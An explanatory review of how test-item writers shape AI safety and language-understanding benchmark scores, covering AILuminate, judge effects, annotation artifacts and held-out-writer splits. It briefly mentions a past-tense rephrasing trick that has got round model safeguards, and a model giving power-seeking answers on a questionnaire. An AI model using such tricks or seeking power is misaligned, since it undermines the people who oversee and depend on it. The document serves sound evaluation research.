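# How much safety evaluation results depend on who wrote the test items

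## What a test writer contributes to a safety score

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when a request or situation could lead to harm. Testers give the model a set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and count how often its responses break a stated rule. They convert the count to a percentage or grade, which people use to compare models and decide which to release or buy.

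The prompts in a safety test may come from a crowdworker, a specialist in attacks on AI systems, a contractor's staff or another language model. Different writers given the same specification can produce different scores, and this difference is called a writer effect. For example, on one set of questions about the desire for power, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the items written by people and 88% of those written by a language model.

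### From specification to score

One example is AILuminate, a test of general-purpose chatbots from the non-profit association MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) begins with a written standard that names 12 categories of hazard and defines which responses are acceptable in each. A chatbot may describe violent crime, for instance, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The construct is the property that testers want to measure, which here is resistance to hazardous requests.

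MLCommons then hired three organisations to write the prompts, each delivering roughly a third. It had invited six to submit full proposals, out of more than 25 contacts and applications. All three worked from the same brief, which required new prompts spread evenly across the hazards and two imagined users. One user asks outright for hazardous material, and the other adds a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The suppliers chose the particular crime, setting and wording of each prompt.

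AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. Each prompt is an item, a single unit of a test. Software sends the item to the chatbot, collects one response and passes both to the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response is safe. AILuminate's judge is a panel of language models, some of them tuned for this test. The panel's verdicts contribute to a grade that ranges from Poor to Excellent.

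Safety tests usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), and some developers write their own. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the language model A.X K2 with its rivals on 224 Korean prompts, which came from the developer's own annotators and an in-house event. With extended reasoning switched off, A.X K2 failed on 12.1% of the prompts, Qwen3.5 on 21.9% and GLM-5.1 on 66.1%. The gap may well be real, but when all the prompts come from one organisation, in this case the developer of the best-scoring model, the results can't separate the models' weaknesses from the kinds of attack that organisation tends to write.

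Beyer and colleagues calculate that when 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval accounts for chance in drawing prompts from a single source. It doesn't account for differences between sources, which is one reason Beyer and colleagues expect the uncertainty about real-world behaviour to be much larger.

### Writer and judge

Safety scores depend on the judge as well as the test writer, so a judge's influence can be mistaken for a writer's. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports results for 12 versions of the instructions to a single judge model. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across those versions. For AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8%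 of the variation in safety ratings to the judge models and 20.8% to differences between items within a hazard category. An item in that analysis is a prompt together with a response, so the 20.8% combines the effects of what the writer asked and what the model answered.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used an "auditor" model to write the user's side of a conversation, a target model to reply, and a judge model to grade the exchange. To separate the effects of these roles, they tried different models in each and computed partial eta-squared, which is the variation due to one role divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no role explains. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (the figures need not add up to one).

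On those numbers, the auditor and the judge matter about equally, but their effects differ when the aim is to compare two models. A strict judge lowers both models' scores, so much of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A different auditor asks different questions, which may lower one model's score but not the other's, and Gautam and colleagues concluded that this influence does not cancel in the same way. They did not measure how much of the judge's influence cancels, so the direction of this difference is better supported than its size. Their auditors also did only part of a test writer's job. They all worked from the same eight Norwegian scenarios, so the 0.28 excludes any effect of letting them choose their own.

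### Wording, topics and skill

A writer can influence a score through cues in the wording, the choice of topics and situations, and skill, which determines how hard the items are.

Two writers can ask for the same thing, one in a blunt question and the other inside a scene from a novel. This would hardly matter in a mathematics test, since the right answer stays the same. It matters in a safety test, as Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) point out in *SSP-Bench*, because a refusal depends on how the model interprets intent and context, and a paraphrase or a role-play can change the response while the underlying request stays the same. If most of a writer's harmful items contain an alarming word such as "bomb", a model that refuses whenever the word appears will score well on them, but it may fail on items by a writer who avoids the word. A regularity like this, which comes from how somebody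 wrote the items and is unrelated to the construct, is called an artifact.

Writers have just as much freedom in choosing topics. AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes includes money laundering, labour trafficking, vandalism and hacking, and a writer with a quota to fill will think of some of these sooner than others. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the topic matters in red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model produce harmful output. The study used the same attacking model throughout and varied only its instructions, across 22,500 attacks on five target models. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a harmful response by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Both estimates are rough because they rest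 on three kinds of harm and five targets. Still, the topic mattered nearly as much as the model under test, even with the same attacker.

The test writer's skill matters because an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the attacker is unskilled. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, success rates against the same targets rose overall. AILuminate is designed to exclude the most skilled attackers. Neither of its two hypothetical users is an expert who revises an attack based on the model's answers, so a good grade reflects performance against amateurs.

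An experienced attacker knows which topics a model's safeguards cover poorly and which phrasings get past them, so a higher failure rate on that attacker's items isn't enough to tell whether the topics or the phrasings caused it.

### Levels, rankings and coverage

The simplest effect of changing the test writer is that each model's safety score moves up or down. Deniz and colleagues had a language model write new safety items from a database of documented AI incidents, then compared the results with those from an established collection of tests. GPT-4o fell from 97.3% safe on the established tests to 68.0% on the new items. Some models scored higher on the new items. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%, moving from last to third among the 14 models listed.

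These are large shifts, but the test writer is only one possible cause. The judge and the topics also changed, and the selection procedure favoured hard items on which models disagreed, which deliberately spreads out the scores. The older collection also mixed two constructs, refusal of harmful requests and the absence of offensive language in the output. Deniz and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between the full older collection and the new items was −0.016. It was 0.67 when only the older refusal tests were included, so much of the ranking held once the old and new tests measured roughly the same thing. Across three separate runs of the new pipeline, the average tau was about 0.93, but this measures how well one automated writer reproduces its own ranking, not how well different writers agree.

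A harder set of items does not by itself change how models rank. In an invented example, two writers each produce a set of items from the same specification, and two models are tested on both sets. The table shows the share of items each model fails.

| | Writer 1's items | Writer 2's items | Test with 90% from writer 1 | Test with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
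| Model B | 15% | 16% | 15.1% | 15.5% |

Each total is an average weighted by each writer's share of the items. In the first test, model A scores 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% and model B scores 15.1%, so A looks about twice as safe. With equal shares, A fails more often than B. The order reverses when writer 1's share drops below about 58%, but readers can't work out that threshold from the totals alone.

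The order reverses because model A does 25 points worse on writer 2's items than on writer 1's, while model B does only one point worse. If writer 2's items had been ten points harder for both models, no mixture could have changed the order. A writer effect that differs between models is called a model-by-writer interaction, and only an interaction can reorder them. Collecting more items in the same proportions does not help. With 12,000 items in the first mixture, the margin of error on A's 7.5% is about half a point, and A's lead looks beyond doubt. The right weights depend on which users the score is supposed to represent, so equal shares are not automatically correct either.

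Models' safety rankings change from test to test, but it is hard to attribute the changes to who wrote the items. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four tests for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), in a small analysis of five models and four benchmarks, attributes 58.8% of the random variation in scores to the interaction between model and benchmark. But one of Li and colleagues' tests measures compliance with harmful requests and another measures obedience to instructions hidden in documents or other data, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other whoever wrote the items.

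A false sense of coverage is harder to notice, because it doesn't show in the score. A low failure rate under the heading "privacy" or "weapons" is evidence only about the cases the writers thought of, though it looks like evidence about the whole heading. Li and colleagues counted seven tests devoted mainly to risks in an agent's memory. None checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long history to save space, which happens in ordinary use with no attacker. Wording can leave gaps too. Beyer and colleagues suggest that repetitive prompts in common test sets help to explain why crude tricks, such as putting a harmful request into the past tense, have worked on models. Feffer and colleagues conclude more generally that a test's designers decide what it covers, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its participants were never told to look for.

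### Evidence from older language datasets

Some of the most direct measurements of how item writers affect scores come from tests of language understanding that predate today's chatbots. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, used three datasets that identified the crowdworker who wrote each item. They trained the language model BERT on items from some workers and tested it on items from others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than when the data was split at random, so that the same workers wrote both training and test items.

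Models might score lower on questions from workers absent from the training data because those workers wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each worker's test items into the training data. Accuracy rose quickly on two of the datasets, by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had been unfamiliar with the worker's style. On the third dataset, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the questions were harder.

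The 23-point drop occurred because BERT was trained on items by the same people who wrote its test items. It learned their habits along with the subject matter, and those habits stopped helping when the writers changed. A general-purpose model usually hasn't been trained on items by a safety test's writers. Its responses may still vary with a writer's wording, topics and skill, but it hasn't learned to associate a particular writer's phrasing with a particular answer. The older figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of writer effects in safety scores, even where the same kind of artifact appears.

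There are exceptions. In *ReSI* (2026), models receive safety training on one part of WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, and their final evaluation, labeled "In-distribution safety", includes 2,000 examples from another part. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges a looser link, since its training data and test prompts both go back to one corpus of chats. Performance dropped only modestly on 412 prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it, so familiarity seems to have helped only a little.

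Public test items can also end up in any model's general training data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports an audit of four benchmarks in which such leaks raised scores but seldom changed the order of models. The audit cannot detect a leak that helps every model equally. Its conclusion covers standard benchmarks and may not hold for safety tests, since developers deliberately train against known attacks.

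MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret to make this kind of preparation harder, but developers can ask for a practice set of another 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. The same three suppliers wrote both sets, so a developer who trained a model on the practice prompts would be training it on the test writers' work, much as BERT was trained on examples from the people who wrote its test questions.

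## Cues that writers leave in language-inference and question-answering tests

Much of the early research on writers' artifacts concerns natural language inference, a task that tests whether a model understands how two sentences relate. The model reads a premise, which it must accept as true, and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis could be either.

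Two large datasets for this task date from the late 2010s: SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, describe how crowdworkers wrote them. Each worker saw a premise, which in SNLI was the caption of a photograph, and composed one hypothesis for each label. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The dataset pairs it with these hypotheses:

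| Label | Hypothesis | The writer's shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the description vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

All three hypotheses fit their labels. But when many workers take the same shortcuts, a model can learn that "not" usually means contradiction and label pairs without comparing the two sentences.

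### Hiding the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline measures how accurately a model can predict labels from such cues alone. Researchers delete the premise from every training pair and train a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis. They then run it on the test set, again without premises, and count the correct labels. They compare this score with the score from always picking the most common label, which is about a third when the three labels are equally frequent.

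In principle the classifier should do no better than that program. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example of a hypothesis about two children swimming in a pool. The hypothesis follows from a premise about two boys swimming there, contradicts one about two women swimming there, and is neutral to one about girls playing basketball.

Most SNLI labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Tsuchiya's classifier, which used only the presence of words, reached 63.3%. Gururangan and colleagues added pairs of neighbouring words and reached 67.0%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reached 69.0% with a neural network that processes the words in order. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Word order added little, so most of the information must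 lie in the choice of words. On MultiNLI, which draws its premises from more varied sources such as fiction and telephone speech, Gururangan and colleagues reached 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, against a baseline of about 35%.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same baseline on ten datasets. These are their accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
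|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates about the properties of people and things | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Software generated them and workers rated them | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Software swapped one word of the premise | 61.1 | 57.5 |
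| ADD-1 | Adjectives added to the premise or taken out | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| DPR | A noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only classifier gains most over the baseline on SNLI, but such gains don't always come from a human writer's habits. Some SPR hypotheses state that the experts in a sentence were sentient, or that a campaign was, and anyone who knows what the words mean can label those without the premise. In FN+, the software that swapped words often produced ungrammatical sentences. When Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. A hypothesis-only score above the baseline shows that the hypotheses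 reveal something about the labels, but further evidence is needed to establish how.

SICK is a useful comparison because its sentences, like SNLI's, derive from photo captions. Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK and suggests that rules leave fewer cues than human writers do. That is plausible, but the classifier may have had too little data to learn from. SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, under a hundredth of SNLI's total, and the classifier answered "neutral" for all but eight of the 4,927 test items.

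A cue in the data does harm only if models use it. Tsuchiya took two neural networks trained on complete SNLI pairs and blanked out every word of the test premises. Their accuracy fell from 76.8% and 81.4% to 54.1% and 48.6%, far above the third expected from guessing among three labels. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong.

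They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. The size of that gap needs careful interpretation, though, because the harder group includes items whose cues point to the wrong label as well as items without cues. Gururangan and colleagues also note that if a dataset's owners delete the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels.

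### Finding the cue words

To identify the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Here p(word, label) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(word) and p(label) are their separate probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom by p(word) gives an equivalent form, log [ p(label given word) / p(label) ]. A PMI of zero means the word's presence doesn't change the probability of the label, and a positive value means the label is more likely when the word is present.

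In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. Contradictions make up about a third of the data, so the word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with that label is log₂(0.88 / 0.333), or about 1.4. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, so its PMI is log₂(3), or about 1.58, the highest value possible with three equally common labels.

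Rare words can reach that maximum by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing PMI. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has adjusted counts of 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops from 1.58 to about 0.05. The PMI of a word that occurs 5,000 times, 88% of them in contradictions, drops only from 1.40 to 1.35.

The highest-ranking words suggest how the workers wrote the hypotheses. "Animal" and "instrument" are cues for entailment, since a writer can safely replace "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". "Because" and adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" are cues for neutral, since they add details that the premise doesn't settle. "Sleeping" is a cue for contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat" is probably one because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length is also a cue.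 About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments.

No single word accounts for much of the 67%. Each of the five strongest contradiction cues in SNLI appears in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions. The classifier combines many weak cues, so banning a few words would not have fixed the dataset.

### Questions that need no passage or video

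Question-answering tests have the same weakness. In a video test, a model should have to watch a clip before it chooses among five answers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, trained RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, on the questions and answers alone. It correctly answered 37.3% of the questions in MovieQA and 48.9% in TVQA, where guessing would give 20%. Hiding the question as well lowered accuracy by only two or three points, so most of the information was in the wording of the answers. "Why" questions, whose answers tend to be more complex, were easier to guess than "who" questions.

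Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for the source of such cues in how people work. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with four possible answers. The instructions asked for challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone. Even so, a model that was never given the passage chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time, and one that was never given the question did so 59.5% of the time.

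Malaviya and colleagues recorded each writer's time and keystrokes and looked for six signs of a mental shortcut:

- spending little time on a question
- typing little
- entering the correct answer as the first option
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording from question to question
- copying from the passage

Forty-nine of the writers also took cognitive reflection tests, which consist of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The signs of shortcuts correlated moderately with their scores, which supports the view that taking shortcuts is a tendency of the individual writer.

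Models given only part of the input more often solved questions from the writers who showed these signs most strongly. Time and effort were weaker predictors than the other signs. Part of this result follows from the set-up, because a model that sees only the first and last sentences of a passage will do well on questions whose answers are there. But the link also appeared in 1,982 questions from a separate collection with more varied passages, for every sign except the use of first and last sentences.

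The same writers also tended to show several signs of taking shortcuts. When Malaviya and colleagues took the top quarter of writers on each of the six signs, 14% of writers were in at least four of these groups, compared with the roughly 4% expected if the signs were unrelated. Some overlap is unavoidable because writers who type little usually finish quickly. But neither passage length nor the number of questions a writer had already completed predicted the use of shortcuts, so the writer seems to matter more than the passage or fatigue.

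### Instructions and personal habits

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Don't Blame the Annotator* that many patterns in test items start with the researchers who write the instructions, so individual writers may deserve less blame than they get. They examined 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, and identified the most common phrase pattern in the sample items shown to workers. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's sample items followed this pattern, as did about 60% of the items that workers then wrote. In one set of questions about how long events last, every sample contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

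A correlation like this could arise because "how long" is the natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions with and without seeing samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the instructions contained samples and in 38% when they didn't. In a second task, 32% of the questions written with samples asked for somebody's name, compared with 8% of those written without. The experiment is small, but only the instructions changed, and the effect is large. Part of the pattern still comes from the task itself, since 38% of the duration questions used "how long" even without samples.

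These patterns, such as opening a question with "how long", narrow what the test covers and give an advantage to models that have trained on many similar questions. Unlike SNLI's cues, they don't reveal the answer. When Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven complete datasets, the smaller models scored on average about four points lower on items without the common pattern. Larger models, tested on six of the seven, scored only about one point lower.

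Their sample contains no language-inference data, but SNLI's instructions probably influenced its workers in a similar way. Gururangan and colleagues reproduce the example that SNLI's workers saw, in which the premise describes two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among SNLI's five strongest cues for entailment. The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, catching a stick. The contradiction puts the pets on a couch and contains no negation, so workers who used "nobody" and "no" must have got the idea elsewhere, most likely because negating a sentence is the quickest way to contradict it.

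A cue can therefore be common to all the writers, because of the instructions or a shortcut that occurs to everyone, or it can be specific to one person. Training a model on one writer's items and testing it on another's can show which kind it is, since only a shared cue will still work. Yang and colleagues did this with TVQA's ten most productive writers, using 1,980 training questions and 220 test questions from each. In most combinations, accuracy dropped when the test questions came from a different writer, which indicates personal habits. One writer was a clear exception. The model guessed the answers to that writer's questions with 90% accuracy after training on the writer's own work, and they were also easy to guess after training on other people's questions.

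Yang and colleagues also tested models on a dataset they weren't trained on. A model trained on TVQA scored 33.5% on MovieQA, and one trained on MovieQA scored 31.2% on TVQA. They took the drop as a sign that the cues do not transfer. But both scores are more than ten points above chance, so something did transfer, either general knowledge of how stories go or habits people share when inventing wrong answers.

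Another approach is to test whether a model can recognise who wrote an item. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive writers in each of their datasets. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a writer's items that the model found with the share of its attributions that were right, and has a maximum of 1. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but stayed below 0.5 on MultiNLI. Yet more than half of MultiNLI's labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. It was also the only one of the three datasets where exposure to a writer's items barely helped BERT. MultiNLI's cues therefore seem to be mostly shared among its 380 writers.

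Test items written by a language model can contain the same cues as items written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on the human-written SNLI dataset and then applied them to inference items written by GPT-4. The classifiers labelled 82% and 88% of GPT-4's items correctly, compared with 64% and 72% of SNLI's items.

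Whether recruiting more writers will help depends on how much of a cue they share. Suppose the strength of a cue in one writer's items is m + u, where m is the part all writers share and u is that writer's deviation, which averages zero across people. If N writers contribute equally and independently, the cue's strength in the whole dataset is m plus the average of their deviations. That average is typically about s/√N in size, where s is the typical size of one writer's deviation.

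In an invented example, 80% of the average writer's hypotheses containing the word "no" are contradictions, and individual writers differ from that average by about 15 points. The percentage in a dataset with four writers will typically be within 7.5 points of 80%, and with 100 writers, within 1.5 points. Adding writers will not move the percentage towards the 33% that would make the word uninformative.

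Removing a shared cue requires changing something all the writers have in common. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection of sample items from a growing pool. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cue words across the labels, or running a simple classifier during collection to flag tricks that writers overuse. The same reasoning applies to AILuminate, because its three suppliers worked from one brief. Averaging over them can dilute each supplier's own habits but not habits the brief induced.

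### Partial inputs and current models

The classifiers of 2018 could do little more than pick up statistical regularities in the text, but current models can also reason about what is missing. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice tests. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

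The models' written reasoning contained some shallow tricks, such as picking the odd number out, but more often the models recalled facts or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, these guesses at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it as tentative evidence. If the reasoning is roughly accurate, much of the models' success without the question depends on the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

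Some tests still contain exploitable wording, however. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer options without the questions, much as researchers did in 2018. It scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. On GoldenSwag, a version of an older test edited to remove such problems, it scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original.

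Without the training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options, so prompting alone can miss cues that a model could learn through training. This weakens a reassuring result from *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. *SEA-NLI* reports that two models given only the hypothesis had F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random answers, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But if the scores are averages over three equally common labels, a model that always gave the same answer would get about 17%. The low scores may show only that the models fell back on one label when they had no premise. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a better test.

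Some of these shortcuts affect comparisons between models less than one would expect from the headline numbers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice tests and counted an item as having a shortcut only if models could find the answer from the options alone but could not reconstruct the question. This criterion reduced the share of suspect items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Removing the shortcut items from all 12 tests left the ranking of ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear questions or implausible wrong answers, moved some models by up to two places. The ten models' average scores ranged widely, from 53% to 88%, so a ranking of closer competitors might be less stable. Items from student exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or software.

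*MMGist* (2026) reports that models given text-and-image tests without the images answered 66.7% of the items in AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which covers college subjects. It attributes this to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to questions that models can answer from general knowledge.

Training a model on a test's text can help show whether it answers from wording patterns or from general knowledge, because this training teaches the patterns but little general knowledge. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), such training raised the score of a model that saw no images by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding that software generates from templates. The training added little on MMMU, although GPT-4o can answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice items in that test without the image.

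A recent test of visual reasoning is much harder to answer by guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a control run in which GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, attempted all 522 tasks without the pictures and videos. It passed 67 at least once in three attempts, often on questions with only two possible answers, but passed only four all three times.

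## Testing on writers absent from the training data

A model that has learned one writer's habits can use them only on that writer's items. A held-out-writer split measures how much such habits help, by ensuring that no writer contributes to both the training part and the test part of a dataset. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group the items by writer.
2. Assign each group as a whole to training or to test.
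3. Train the model on the training part and score it on the test part.
4. Do the same with a random split of equal size, in which most writers have items on both sides, and compare the scores.
5. Repeat with other writers held out.

The sizes must match because a model that trains on fewer items usually scores lower, whoever wrote them. Repetition is necessary because some writers' items are harder than others. Three accuracies help to separate difficulty from familiarity:

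- R, the accuracy on a random split
- F, the accuracy on one writer's items after training on some of that writer's other items
- H, the accuracy on the same writer's items after training on none of that writer's work

The drop that researchers observe is R − H, which they can write as a sum:

R − H = (R − F) + (F − H)

R − F is how much harder this writer's items are than the average item, and F − H is the benefit of knowing the writer's habits. In an invented example, R is 80%, F is 90% and H is 75%. The observed drop, R − H, is only 5 points, even though familiarity adds 15, because the writer's items are 10 points easier than average. Across all writers in a dataset, weighted by number of items, R − F averages about zero because R is itself an average over the writers. With only a few writers held out, the average drop still mixes difficulty with familiarity.

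Some papers use "annotator" for the people who label texts, which can cause confusion. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes an "annotator split" in which no labeller appears in both the training and test data, but the same text can. This tests whether a model can predict a new person's judgements, not how well it handles a new person's writing.

### Three datasets that identify their writers

Geva and colleagues followed this procedure on three datasets of very different sizes, using BERT each time. A few people had written a large share of the items in each dataset. The changes in the last two rows are in percentage points, relative to a random split of the same size.

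| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without writer IDs | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with writer IDs | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change with one productive writer held out | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |
| Change with five minor writers held out | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

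To test whether knowing who wrote an item helps a model answer it, Geva and colleagues added a writer ID to the text of every item and retrained BERT. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Models don't normally receive an ID, so they would have to recognise the writer from the text. BERT could do this for CommonsenseQA's most productive writers. It also recognised OpenBookQA's top writer, who wrote 24% of the questions, with an F1 of 0.8.

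Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then five groups of five people who had written little. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 16.7 points on average. The group with the 23-point drop contains only about 44 questions, and with so few, chance alone typically moves accuracy by 7 or 8 points. But chance is unlikely to explain large drops in all five groups.

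Results on the other datasets were mixed. Two of CommonsenseQA's five groups scored lower and three scored higher, but the differences varied too much between repetitions to support a conclusion. MultiNLI's results are much steadier because its groups have about 6,000 items each. Accuracy fell by 1.1 to 4.6 points for three of them and rose by 0.5 and 2.5 points for two.

When single productive writers were held out, the average change was within two points of zero on every dataset. This could mean that familiarity with a writer has no effect, or that these writers' items are easier than average. To help distinguish the two, Geva and colleagues controlled for difficulty by moving some of the held-out writer's items into training and removing as many other items to keep the training set the same size.

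The recovery held for all five productive writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. In the notation above, F − H was 10 to 20 points while R − H averaged close to zero, so R − F must have been strongly negative. These writers' questions were easier than average for a model that had learned their habits, perhaps because people who write hundreds of questions start to repeat themselves. Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI showed no such recovery because it is larger and its examples are spread more evenly across writers, which made the model less sensitive to any one of them.

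The control covers only the productive writers, so item difficulty may still explain part of the 23-point drop among minor writers. It also doesn't separate phrasing from subject matter, since a writer who keeps returning to the same few topics would produce the same recovery.

### Video questions and adversarial inference items

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on the ten most productive writers of TVQA, the set of questions about television clips. They trained RoBERTa on nine writers' questions and tested it on the remaining writer's, holding out each writer once. For comparison, they used one split with all ten writers in both the training and test sets, where accuracy was 50.6%. Accuracy was 1.7 to 20.6 points lower than this for nine of the held-out writers. It was 23.2 points higher for the other writer, whose questions were easy to guess after training on almost anyone's work.

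RoBERTa never saw the clips, so a drop in its accuracy means that separating the writers made the questions harder to answer without the clips. With all ten writers weighted equally, its average accuracy fell from 50.6% to 42.4%. Random guessing gives 20%, so the separation removed about 8 of the 31 points above chance. The other 22 or so come from general knowledge or from cues that many writers share, and splitting by writer can't remove those shared cues.

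Dataset designers can also set writers aside from the start. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI* for a language-inference dataset with about 163,000 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses meant to mislead a model, saw its answer immediately, and tried again if it was right. Some workers' pairs went only into the test set. The table compares accuracy (in percent) on the whole test set with accuracy on those workers' pairs. Models with "none" in the second column were trained only on older datasets.

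| Model | Training on Adversarial NLI | Whole test set | Reserved writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| RoBERTa | None | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT | All three rounds | 49.3 | 44.2 |
| RoBERTa | All three rounds | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| XLNet | All three rounds | 55.1 | 52.0 |

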